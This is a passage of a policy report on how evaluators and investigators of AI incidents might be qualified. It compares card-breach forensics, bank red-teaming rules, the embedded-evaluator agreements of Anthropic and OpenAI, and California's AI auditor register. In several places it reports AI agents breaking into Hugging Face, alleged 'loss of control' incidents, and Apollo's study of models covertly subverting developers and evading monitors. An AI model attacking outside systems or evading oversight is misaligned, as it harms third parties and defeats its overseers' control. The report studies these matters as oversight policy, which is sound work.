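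The PCI Security Standards Council has since relaxed its independence requirements for approved firms. *Notable Updates Published to the PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program* describes the requirements as "more flexible" and attributes the changes largely to feedback from those firms. Requests for looser rules deserve some suspicion when they come from the firms bound by them. But the Council also required firms to disclose any actual or perceived conflict in both the preliminary and final reports of each case, which is a real improvement over a general check made in advance.

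### Control of the scope and the report

The company under investigation picks the firm, negotiates the fee and pays it, but the card companies have several ways to limit the client's influence. The PCI Security Standards Council has the investigator set the scope, and the card companies can change it. The contract must state that the client does not direct or control the investigation. The firm certifies in every final report that the client neither influenced nor approved the findings.

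The client also cannot see the report early, because the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can PFIs provide reports to their clients before sending the report* requires investigators to send it to the client, the card companies and the affected banks at the same time. The card companies can ask for drafts, working papers and a record of what changed between versions. If the client persuaded an investigator to drop a finding after the first draft, the card companies could see that it had been removed.

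Visa can reject a report that does not meet its requirements and order a second investigation by a different firm, at the company's expense. If Visa has asked for an approved firm, it does not recognise a report from an unapproved one. A company that looks for a lenient investigator may therefore have to pay for two investigations.

OpenAI, by contrast, set the dates in scope for METR and Redwood and commented on four rounds of drafts. Part of the difference is the audience. Card investigators write for the card companies and banks, while METR and Redwood wrote for the public, and a company has a stronger case for checking a text that will reveal its security arrangements to everyone. If a regulator is to receive the full report, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, an AI scheme could adopt the card rule and have the investigator send it to the regulator and the company at the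 same time.

### One breach, day by day

Suppose a large British online retailer finds malicious code on its checkout page on Monday 14 September 2026. The case is invented, including the dates when Visa orders an investigation and the investigator finishes, but the deadlines come from Visa's current rules.

| Date | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | The retailer finds the code and disconnects the server, but leaves it running | 0 |
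| 17 September | Last day to notify Visa | 3 |
| 20 September | Last day to send a written incident report, if the retailer notified Visa on the 17th | 6 |
| 22 September | Visa orders an investigation by an approved firm | 8 |
| 29 September | Last day to sign a contract with the firm | 15 |
| 6 October | Last day for the preliminary report, if the parties signed on the 29th | 22 |
| 27 November | The firm completes its investigation | 74 |
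| 11 December | Last day for the final report | 88 |
| 1 February 2027 | Visa's monthly fee starts to apply if the investigation is still open | 140 |

The retailer leaves the server running because switching it off would wipe its memory. Visa strongly recommends this to every company that suspects a breach, along with keeping logs and asking any cloud provider to do the same. Some of the most easily lost evidence then survives even if the contract takes another two weeks. The retailer must also send Visa the card numbers at risk within three days of discovering that criminals have obtained them.

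The parties in this example sign on day 15, whereas OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood nine days after it recognised its agents' role. An approved list does not by itself make an investigation start sooner than a cooperative company could arrange without one. The list's deadlines matter most when the company would prefer to wait. Visa's rules also set no deadline for Visa to decide whether to order an investigation, or for completing the analysis.

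To discourage delay, Visa charges fees once an investigation has been open for four full calendar months. Larger merchants, banks and payment processors pay $10,000 a month, and smaller merchants pay $3,000 once. The monthly fee is small for a big processor, although Visa can impose separate penalties for breaking its rules. The grace period suggests that Visa expects some investigations to take months, even in a field with a settled method.

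A preliminary report makes sense for AI incidents too, but a short deadline limits what it can contain. The Council's 2019 requirements let a firm start work as late as the fifth business day after signing, which is also the day the preliminary report is due, so a firm that waited that long would have almost nothing to report. An early report on an AI incident could still list the model versions involved, the safeguards that were active and the records the company had preserved.

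Other participants in the card system set different timetables. Elavon's *Account Data Compromise Guide*, for businesses whose card payments Elavon processes, allows five days to identify an investigator, ten to sign a contract and five more for work to begin. A merchant that took all ten days to sign could miss Visa's deadline. Solidgate's *Data protection*, a payment company's guidance for its merchants, lists a 72-hour Mastercard limit for engaging an investigator. A merchant that accepts both Visa and Mastercard would have to meet the shorter limit. AI developers could face similarly conflicting deadlines if several governments set their own for the same incident.

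### Retainers, and the evidence on speed

A company can shorten the sequence by signing with an investigator before a breach. ERMProtect offers a retainer with no annual fee that settles the contract, confidentiality terms and prices in advance. The firm promises a first call within eight hours, an investigation that begins within one business day, and a preliminary report within five. If the British retailer had such a retainer and used it on 22 September, work could start on 23 September instead of as late as 6 October.

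These are a vendor's promises, and ERMProtect doesn't report how often it keeps them. The offer also includes a 15% discount on related advisory services, but a client that bought security advice from the firm could disqualify the firm as its investigator under Visa's rule. Anyone writing a standing agreement for AI incidents should check for the same conflict, since a developer will naturally want to give ordinary testing work to the evaluator it already has under contract.

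There appears to be no published evidence that approved firms investigate faster or more accurately than other firms, or that the shared list of 2011 shortened investigations. Some of the data must exist, because the Council collects scores for each case. It labels each case with a number that does not identify the client, so it could publish yearly totals without exposing anyone.

Evidence of a shortage of investigators is indirect. The 2019 requirements let a firm work outside its approved regions, with the Council's consent, where too few firms may be available, so the Council evidently thought a shortage was possible. It has also cut its fees significantly in every region. Neither fact shows that a breached company has had to wait for an investigator.

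Visa does not require an approved firm for every breach, which reduces the demand on those firms. It may order an "independent investigation" instead, for which a company can hire any suitably qualified firm within the same five business days. If the company fails to contain the breach within 60 business days, Visa may require an approved investigator. Regulators could treat AI incidents the same way and reserve the few evaluators who can examine a model's training for cases that investigators cannot explain from logs.

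### Britain's two tiers of incident response

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, approves companies at two levels under its Cyber Incident Response scheme. Enhanced Level companies can deal with sophisticated attacks on networks of national significance, such as those of central government and critical infrastructure. Standard Level companies help ordinary businesses, charities and local authorities with more common attacks.

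The NCSC assesses the Enhanced Level companies itself. For the Standard Level, it relies on two partners: CREST, an industry body that accredits security companies, and IASME, a certification company. This lets the government use its scarce experts to assess the few firms that may have to face a hostile state, while the Standard Level list can grow.

Unlike the card programme, the scheme generally lets a business that suffers an attack hire whomever it likes, though the NCSC recommends approved companies. It also gives no outside party the right to receive the report. The scheme helps victims find competent help quickly, but a similar scheme for AI would do little to inform the public if a developer preferred to keep an incident quiet.

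An AI version of the tiers would need a different dividing line. The NCSC can sort attacks by the importance of the network and the skill of the attacker, which are both often fairly clear early on. When a model misbehaves, it may be unclear at first whether the cause is a badly written system prompt or months of training. Lower-tier investigators would need a duty to hand over the case, with the evidence intact, once they could no longer explain what happened from the logs.

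### Red-teamers who attack banks

Financial supervisors approve red-teamers because these testers attack banks' live systems with permission, and a careless one could interrupt payments or expose customers' data. The Bank of England has run such tests since 2014 under a framework called CBEST. A threat intelligence company first works out who is likely to attack a particular bank and how. A second team then imitates those attacks, and only a small group inside the bank knows about the test.

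The bank hires and pays both teams, but it must choose companies that CREST has accredited for CBEST work. Its supervisors take part from the start, agreeing which services the test should cover, reviewing the results and monitoring the bank's plan for repairs. Their say over scope prevents the bank from quietly leaving out the system it is most worried about. METR and Redwood lacked that kind of control at OpenAI.

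The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. It puts more weight on a tester's record. Under its original procurement guidelines, a threat intelligence company should provide at least three references from earlier assignments, and a red-team company at least five. A team at the central bank or another authority oversees each test and can refuse to recognise it if it departs from the framework.

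Each country could choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied across the EU since January 2025, made threat-led penetration testing compulsory, normally at least every three years, for the financial companies that authorities select. Article 27 requires testers to have a high reputation, proven expertise in threat intelligence and red-teaming, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. They must also supply an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test.

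The same article lets testers follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework instead of being certified, but following one is little evidence of skill. The technical standards that the European Commission adopted in 2025 partly make up for this by requiring experience. The manager of an external red team needs at least five years in the field, and at least two other members need two years each. The company must also provide five references.

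DORA also limits a financial company's use of its own staff for testing. The authority must approve internal testers and check that they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence must come from outside the company, and every third test must use external testers. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly as significant institutions, must use external testers every time. AI developers do much of their red-teaming internally, and an equivalent rule would allow that to continue while ensuring that outsiders regularly test the most important systems.

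After the test, the authority issues an attestation that it met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure. An AI developer that operates in many countries would benefit from the same arrangement, because one properly supervised test could replace several.

Evidence on the quality of the testers is as thin here as it is for card breaches. The Bank of England's published summaries of the weaknesses that CBEST tests have found in financial companies show that the tests find real problems. But the summaries do not compare accredited testers with others, so they cannot show how much accreditation contributes. The Commission's standards allow a financial company, in exceptional circumstances and with precautions, to hire testers who do not meet every condition. This exception suggests that regulators feared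 a shortage of testers, but it does not show whether there was one.

### How far the analogy holds

An investigator of a card breach knows that the thieves wanted card numbers, expiry dates, security codes and PINs, and that this data passes through a limited set of systems. The PCI Security Standards Council can therefore prescribe a 16-step method and list the logs that every investigator has to read. It expects the evidence procedures to let a third party repeat the processes and get the same results.

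The causes of a model's behaviour have neither a standard list of data to search for nor a settled method for finding them.

| | Card breach | Misbehaving AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Known types of card data and the route by which they left | Varies with the incident; may include the model's written reasoning and its training data |
| How to test the explanation | Close the route and check that card data is safe | Change the instructions, the model or its training and see whether the behaviour changes |
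| Evidence from outside the company | Fraud on cards that customers had all used at the same shop | Often only the victims' logs, or nothing |
| What counts as finished | The cause is known and the repair works | No agreed standard |

The third row greatly affects how well anyone can check the investigator. When banks see fraud on many cards, they can trace the cards to a shop where all the cardholders had paid, sometimes before the shop knows it has a problem. Visa treats such a pattern as one reason to order an investigation. If the investigator then reported that no card data had left the shop, Visa would have grounds to doubt the report. A regulator reading a report on why a model deceived its users usually has no comparable evidence of its own.

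The analogy with card investigations fits some parts of an AI incident much better than others. Card investigators routinely use logs to answer questions like what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack and in what order, and their rules for copying evidence and recording who handled it would work here too. But they don't have to investigate anything like the agents' motives, which METR and Redwood found much harder to determine.

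An AI scheme could therefore borrow the card programme's contract terms, evidence rules and reporting deadlines almost unchanged. It could also copy the Council's rule that when an investigation is inconclusive, the firm must explain why. That rule would be useful more often in AI, and it would help investigators admit that they don't know the cause instead of presenting the most likely explanation as a finding.

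The entry requirements transfer less well to AI. The Council can ask for two recent reports because companies regularly lose card data, and financial regulators can ask for five years of red-teaming experience because the profession is old enough. Few organisations could yet submit two independent reports on serious AI incidents, and hardly anyone has that much experience investigating AI agents. A scheme that copied these thresholds today would start with a nearly empty list, or with security firms that qualified through work on ordinary computer intrusions.

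## Evaluators under standing agreements at AI companies

AI companies have begun to qualify evaluators by contract rather than wait for an approved list. A company picks an organisation it considers competent, checks the people who will do the work, and settles what they may see and publish. It can judge candidates by work they have already done for it, so it does not need entry thresholds that almost nobody in a new profession could meet. However, only the company being evaluated has vetted the evaluators.

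On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. He promised "employee-like access", according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published by Boise State Public Radio.

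Such access would have been a large change. In June, METR (2026) had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR published it. Outside evaluators also tended to start late in a model's development. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator cannot check with access only to the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs the model.

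### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic withheld.

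Anthropic is developing three levels for external evaluators, and METR is at the highest. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The third adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also preparing to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. What Anthropic pays SecureBio and Faculty, if anything, does not appear to be public.

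Britain's two levels of incident response rank firms by skill, whereas Anthropic's levels set how much an evaluator may see and publish. Anthropic's levels can still work as a kind of probation, because the company has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. Watching an evaluator do a real job is a better test of competence than reading its old reports. But SecureBio has a reason to be lenient, because the company whose report it is reviewing decides whether it gets those rights.

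Anthropic has published two conditions for evaluators. Evaluators need expertise in assessing the most capable models, which includes understanding how tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. They also need independence, so they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Both conditions are reasonable, but Anthropic decides who meets them. By contrast, the PCI Security Standards Council approves investigators of payment card breaches, whom other companies hire.

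### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

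Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. The eleven-week stay was far longer than the six days METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.

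Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on that evidence, though another expert might have disagreed.

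A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That METR could publish this disagreement is modest evidence that its rights cover unwelcome findings, though a finding that Anthropic had negligently harmed someone would be a harder test.

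Neither document came from the embedded team. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. METR is also conducting a separate investigation into the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* No report from that investigation appears to have been published by late November, and its terms do not appear to be public.

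Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text.

| METR's work in 2026 | Company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve it | Unknown |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic could redact any part or block publication | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
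| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Too early to tell |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which it had the power to block, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less power. This is probably because METR had seen more sensitive material for the November assessment, which drew on secret data about unreleased models, while the earlier review used only Anthropic's internal risk report. As evaluators get deeper access, companies will probably find more to redact, so the right to describe redactions will become more important.

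### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in his newsletter, thezvi. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

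| Evaluator | Task | Access | Place and length of work | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people inside OpenAI for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions whose effect Apollo can explain |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Unclear | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
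| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; place unclear | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

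OpenAI does not appear to have published what it pays any of the four. This matters least for METR, which usually refuses payment, and most for Goodfire, whose work thezvi's newsletter describes as looking much like a contractor's. The newsletter also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but helping OpenAI's researchers fix their models is different from telling the public whether those models are safe.

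Apollo has published the most detail about its agreement. It will examine whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal such attempts. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

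Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a hint from an employee can still point Apollo toward evidence. The rule works less well when the evidence lies outside the models and dates that Apollo has agreed to examine.

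Critics argue that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees the company has not already approved.

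The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee can normally message a colleague without asking permission. OpenAI is right that there are no agreed standards, but Anthropic had given METR broader terms a month earlier. Mother Jones reports that METR's October proposal for this kind of assessment called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

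OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The three had ostensibly shared information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, according to thezvi, and they now accuse OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Their grievance against OpenAI is a reason for caution about their account. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators, and no access clause can fully make up for that.

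### The White House Accord

Both companies link their agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that AI companies signed on 29 September. The signatories agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Their internal teams are to deal with these risks, and an independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the response.

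Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business if governments or customers insisted on accredited assessors.

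Her commercial interest is a better reason to doubt her remedy than to doubt her objection, because the companies' own agreements support the objection. Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced that METR could publish findings the company cannot veto. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord. One of those agreements is for work intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The Accord provides no basis for counting METR's work as independent assessment but not the work for OpenAI's researchers.

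Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed. She adds that people who understand model behaviour and people who audit company controls have different skills, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. This caveat applies to Schellman's staff as much as to METR's, which makes her more credible.

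### The dispute over editorial control

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Another said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would describe the limits of its own work at Anthropic.

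Some secrecy is justified. In a Financial Express opinion article, a start-up investor argues that an evaluator should not be free to publish a model's exact weaknesses and the steps to exploit them. For example, if SecureBio found a way to make a model give useful help with a biological weapon, the public would need to know that the safeguard had failed, but almost nobody would need the prompt that defeated it.

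McCandlish gives a different reason for the redactions in METR's November report. He writes that publishing exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is coherent, but the safety and commercial reasons justify the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which one decided a particular case. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a further interest in what the report disclosed.

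Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, argues for openness in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can report just a conclusion because readers know the standards behind it, but evaluators of AI risk have few such standards. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop them while it has to rely on opaque judgment.

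The Financial Express article suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which dangerous details to withhold. The evaluator would keep control of its conclusions, and the published version would record the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This would work well for a prompt that defeats a safeguard, because a specialist can judge how much harm it could do, but less well for trade secrets, because the company knows their value best and has reason to exaggerate it. A standing agreement could name the reviewer in advance and require the company to give separate reasons for security and commercial redactions.

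### Whether an incident would trigger the agreements

OpenAI's agreements are for planned assessments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Apollo's four claims follow that approach. Apollo's work covers only agreed models and periods, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Neither agreement appears to oblige OpenAI to call anyone in after an incident. According to thezvi, METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example.

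Suppose that in April 2027 agents built on a small OpenAI research model break into a supplier's network. If Apollo had started on 16 November, its four months would have ended in mid-March. METR's first assessment would have covered a different model, and Transluce would have been studying tests. OpenAI would have to negotiate new terms with one of the four evaluators, as it did in July 2026. It could do so quickly, since all four would have staff who knew its systems and had worked under its security rules, but it would again decide the scope after learning what had gone wrong.

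If a model within Apollo's scope made a serious attempt at subversion during Apollo's stay, Apollo would have a reason to look at the incident even without a separate agreement to investigate. The attempt would be directly relevant to Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

Anthropic's agreement comes closer to a standing arrangement for incidents. METR already works inside the company, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about it. The three exclusions could still cause problems, especially the one for legally privileged information. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers after the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic did the same after an incident, it could treat the security firm's analysis as privileged and withhold it from METR. The exclusion of customer data could be just as serious if the people harmed were customers. A better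 contract would guarantee METR the underlying logs, however the lawyers handled their own analysis, and let customers consent to the release of records about them.

The trigger for an investigation also needs a threshold. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If each investigation took 28 days, as the Hugging Face one did, a single team would need more than six years to complete them all. An agreement could reserve full investigations for incidents that harm outsiders or involve an attempt to evade monitoring, and require the company to give the evaluator a short log of the rest.

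Someone also has to pay for evaluators to be available at short notice. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly for investigating AI incidents. It could use some of the money to keep people ready without charging the company they might investigate. Smaller evaluators would probably need a retainer.

### Investigating a failure the evaluator was there to catch

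An embedded evaluator who misses a warning sign has a reason to conclude later that nobody could have seen it. The payment card industry avoids this problem by barring investigators from companies whose security they recently assessed. METR would have this problem at OpenAI if an attack got past the monitoring system that METR helped stress-test in the summer and has provisionally agreed to assess again.

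METR would also have advantages that an investigation would lose by excluding it altogether. It would know how the monitors worked and could begin at once. It might also hold notes from before the incident that OpenAI could not have altered, which would help with the completeness problem that the Hugging Face investigators faced.

A sensible division of work would have METR help reconstruct what happened and hand over its earlier notes, while an evaluator that had not worked on the monitors judged why they failed. The second evaluator should also examine METR's earlier tests. OpenAI now has enough evaluators to try this, although Apollo also has a conflict of interest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI that stress-tested training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. If one of those methods later failed, someone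 other than Apollo should explain why.

Apollo's right to publish the limits of its work would help outsiders assign responsibility for a later failure. Its reports are to list the questions it could not assess, so readers would know that Apollo was not in a position to catch a failure involving one of them. They would also know to look for another investigator if the failure involved a claim that Apollo had endorsed.

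Anthropic would find it harder to divide the work this way because METR is the only evaluator it has named at the third level, and SecureBio's current job concerns chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic's monitors missed an attack that METR had also missed, the company would have to bring in a new team as evidence was starting to disappear. It could avoid that by approving a second evaluator now, agreeing on terms with it and keeping it out of routine assessments. That evaluator would take longer than METR to learn the systems, but it would have no earlier judgment of its own to defend.

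## California's register of AI auditors

From 2029, companies in California that want to approve a second evaluator will be able to search a public register of AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates the register, and SB 813, which lets the state designate some auditors as having demonstrated expertise. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction, although it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

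### Who has to register

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered people and firms from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by the same date. The enacted text defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A firm that checks whether hiring software has the controls California requires would have to register, but a red-teamer who tries to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt probably would not, unless a state law required the safeguard being tested.

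The original draft applied only to audits that a state statute required, and no such requirement existed at the time, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law has no such limit, so it also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily.

It is less clear whether the law covers post-incident investigations. METR and Redwood examined what OpenAI's agents did and why, which is arguably not an audit of controls. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so any control promised in the framework is arguably necessary for compliance with state law. An unregistered investigator might be allowed to study the agents' behaviour but not to judge whether the promised safeguards worked, which is what a regulator would most want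 to know. The agency can adopt regulations, and ideally it would use them to settle this question before 2029.

### What the agency checks

An applicant submits its business name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a self-description of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must refer to the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It can redact trade secrets. The annual fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

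The agency then issues a registration number and publishes the filing. The law does not require it to verify the certifications, read old reports or examine candidates, and provides no ground for refusing a complete application. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must print the number on their advertisements but need not include that statement, so customers could easily mistake the number for a mark of approval.

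The law requires auditors to be competent but does not make competence a condition of registration. An auditor must assign a team that collectively has the knowledge and skills for the job, including any specialist expertise. The agency would usually find out that a team lacked those skills only after the team had done the audit. The PCI Security Standards Council, by contrast, reads two of an applicant's investigation reports before listing the applicant.

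The law lets the agency adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, so it could probably introduce a proficiency test later without new legislation. However, the law treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules as meeting its standards of independence and competence, apparently including any the agency adds. A new test might therefore apply to METR but not to a large accounting firm.

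### Duties and removal

A registered auditor must give the client a signed report that covers the scope, the results and supporting evidence, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols. The law's most useful provision for investigations is that the report must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. METR and Redwood had no such legal duty and had to agree with OpenAI on what they could disclose about their terms. However, the auditor owes the report only to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

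Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. After an incident, an investigator could use those files to help establish what controls the company had beforehand.

An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Ordinary pay for the audit does not count as such a tie. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, including controls or assessments it designed for the client. That rule is much narrower than Visa's three-year exclusion, and so better suited to a field with few evaluators.

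People cannot work on an audit if they held material responsibility for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. The rule on later employment is weaker. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they can start discussing one as soon as the audit ends. The 2025 draft would have made them wait a year. That would have better protected the public against auditors who hope for an offer, but it might have discouraged researchers from auditing, since AI companies are probably among the main employers of people with their skills.

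Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or punish them for doing so. This protection covers only reports about the auditor's own violations, so an employee who learned that the client had deleted logs would have to rely on other laws, unless the auditor also failed to mention the missing logs in its report. Industry groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that existing laws already protect whistleblowers. Even if the protection is partly redundant, the agency will need employees' complaints, because it doesn't routinely receive audit reports and will have few other ways to find bad ones.

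After a complaint, the agency may investigate. It may remove an auditor for any violation and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The law does not provide for suspending an auditor during this process or for publishing complaints, so a company that needs an auditor quickly could hire one whose removal is pending.

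### SB 813 and the commission that California dropped

SB 813 comes closer to pre-qualification. An earlier version would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to the July analysis *SB 813* (2026) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Legislators removed the commission before passing the bill. The final text, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a smaller role to the Government Operations Agency.

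By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the methods and benchmarks they propose to use, and the documents the agency needs to verify their claims. The agency must consider whether applicants have technically expert staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. The auditors can charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the result. The law doesn't mention a practical test, and it sets no date for the first designation.

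The requirement that a verification organisation have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses could exclude experienced evaluators. Under a strict reading, METR would fail this criterion because it relied on OpenAI's models and credits in the Hugging Face investigation, even though it has more experience of such investigations than almost anyone. The agency could allow evaluators to use a company's tools for a single investigation if they disclosed that use.

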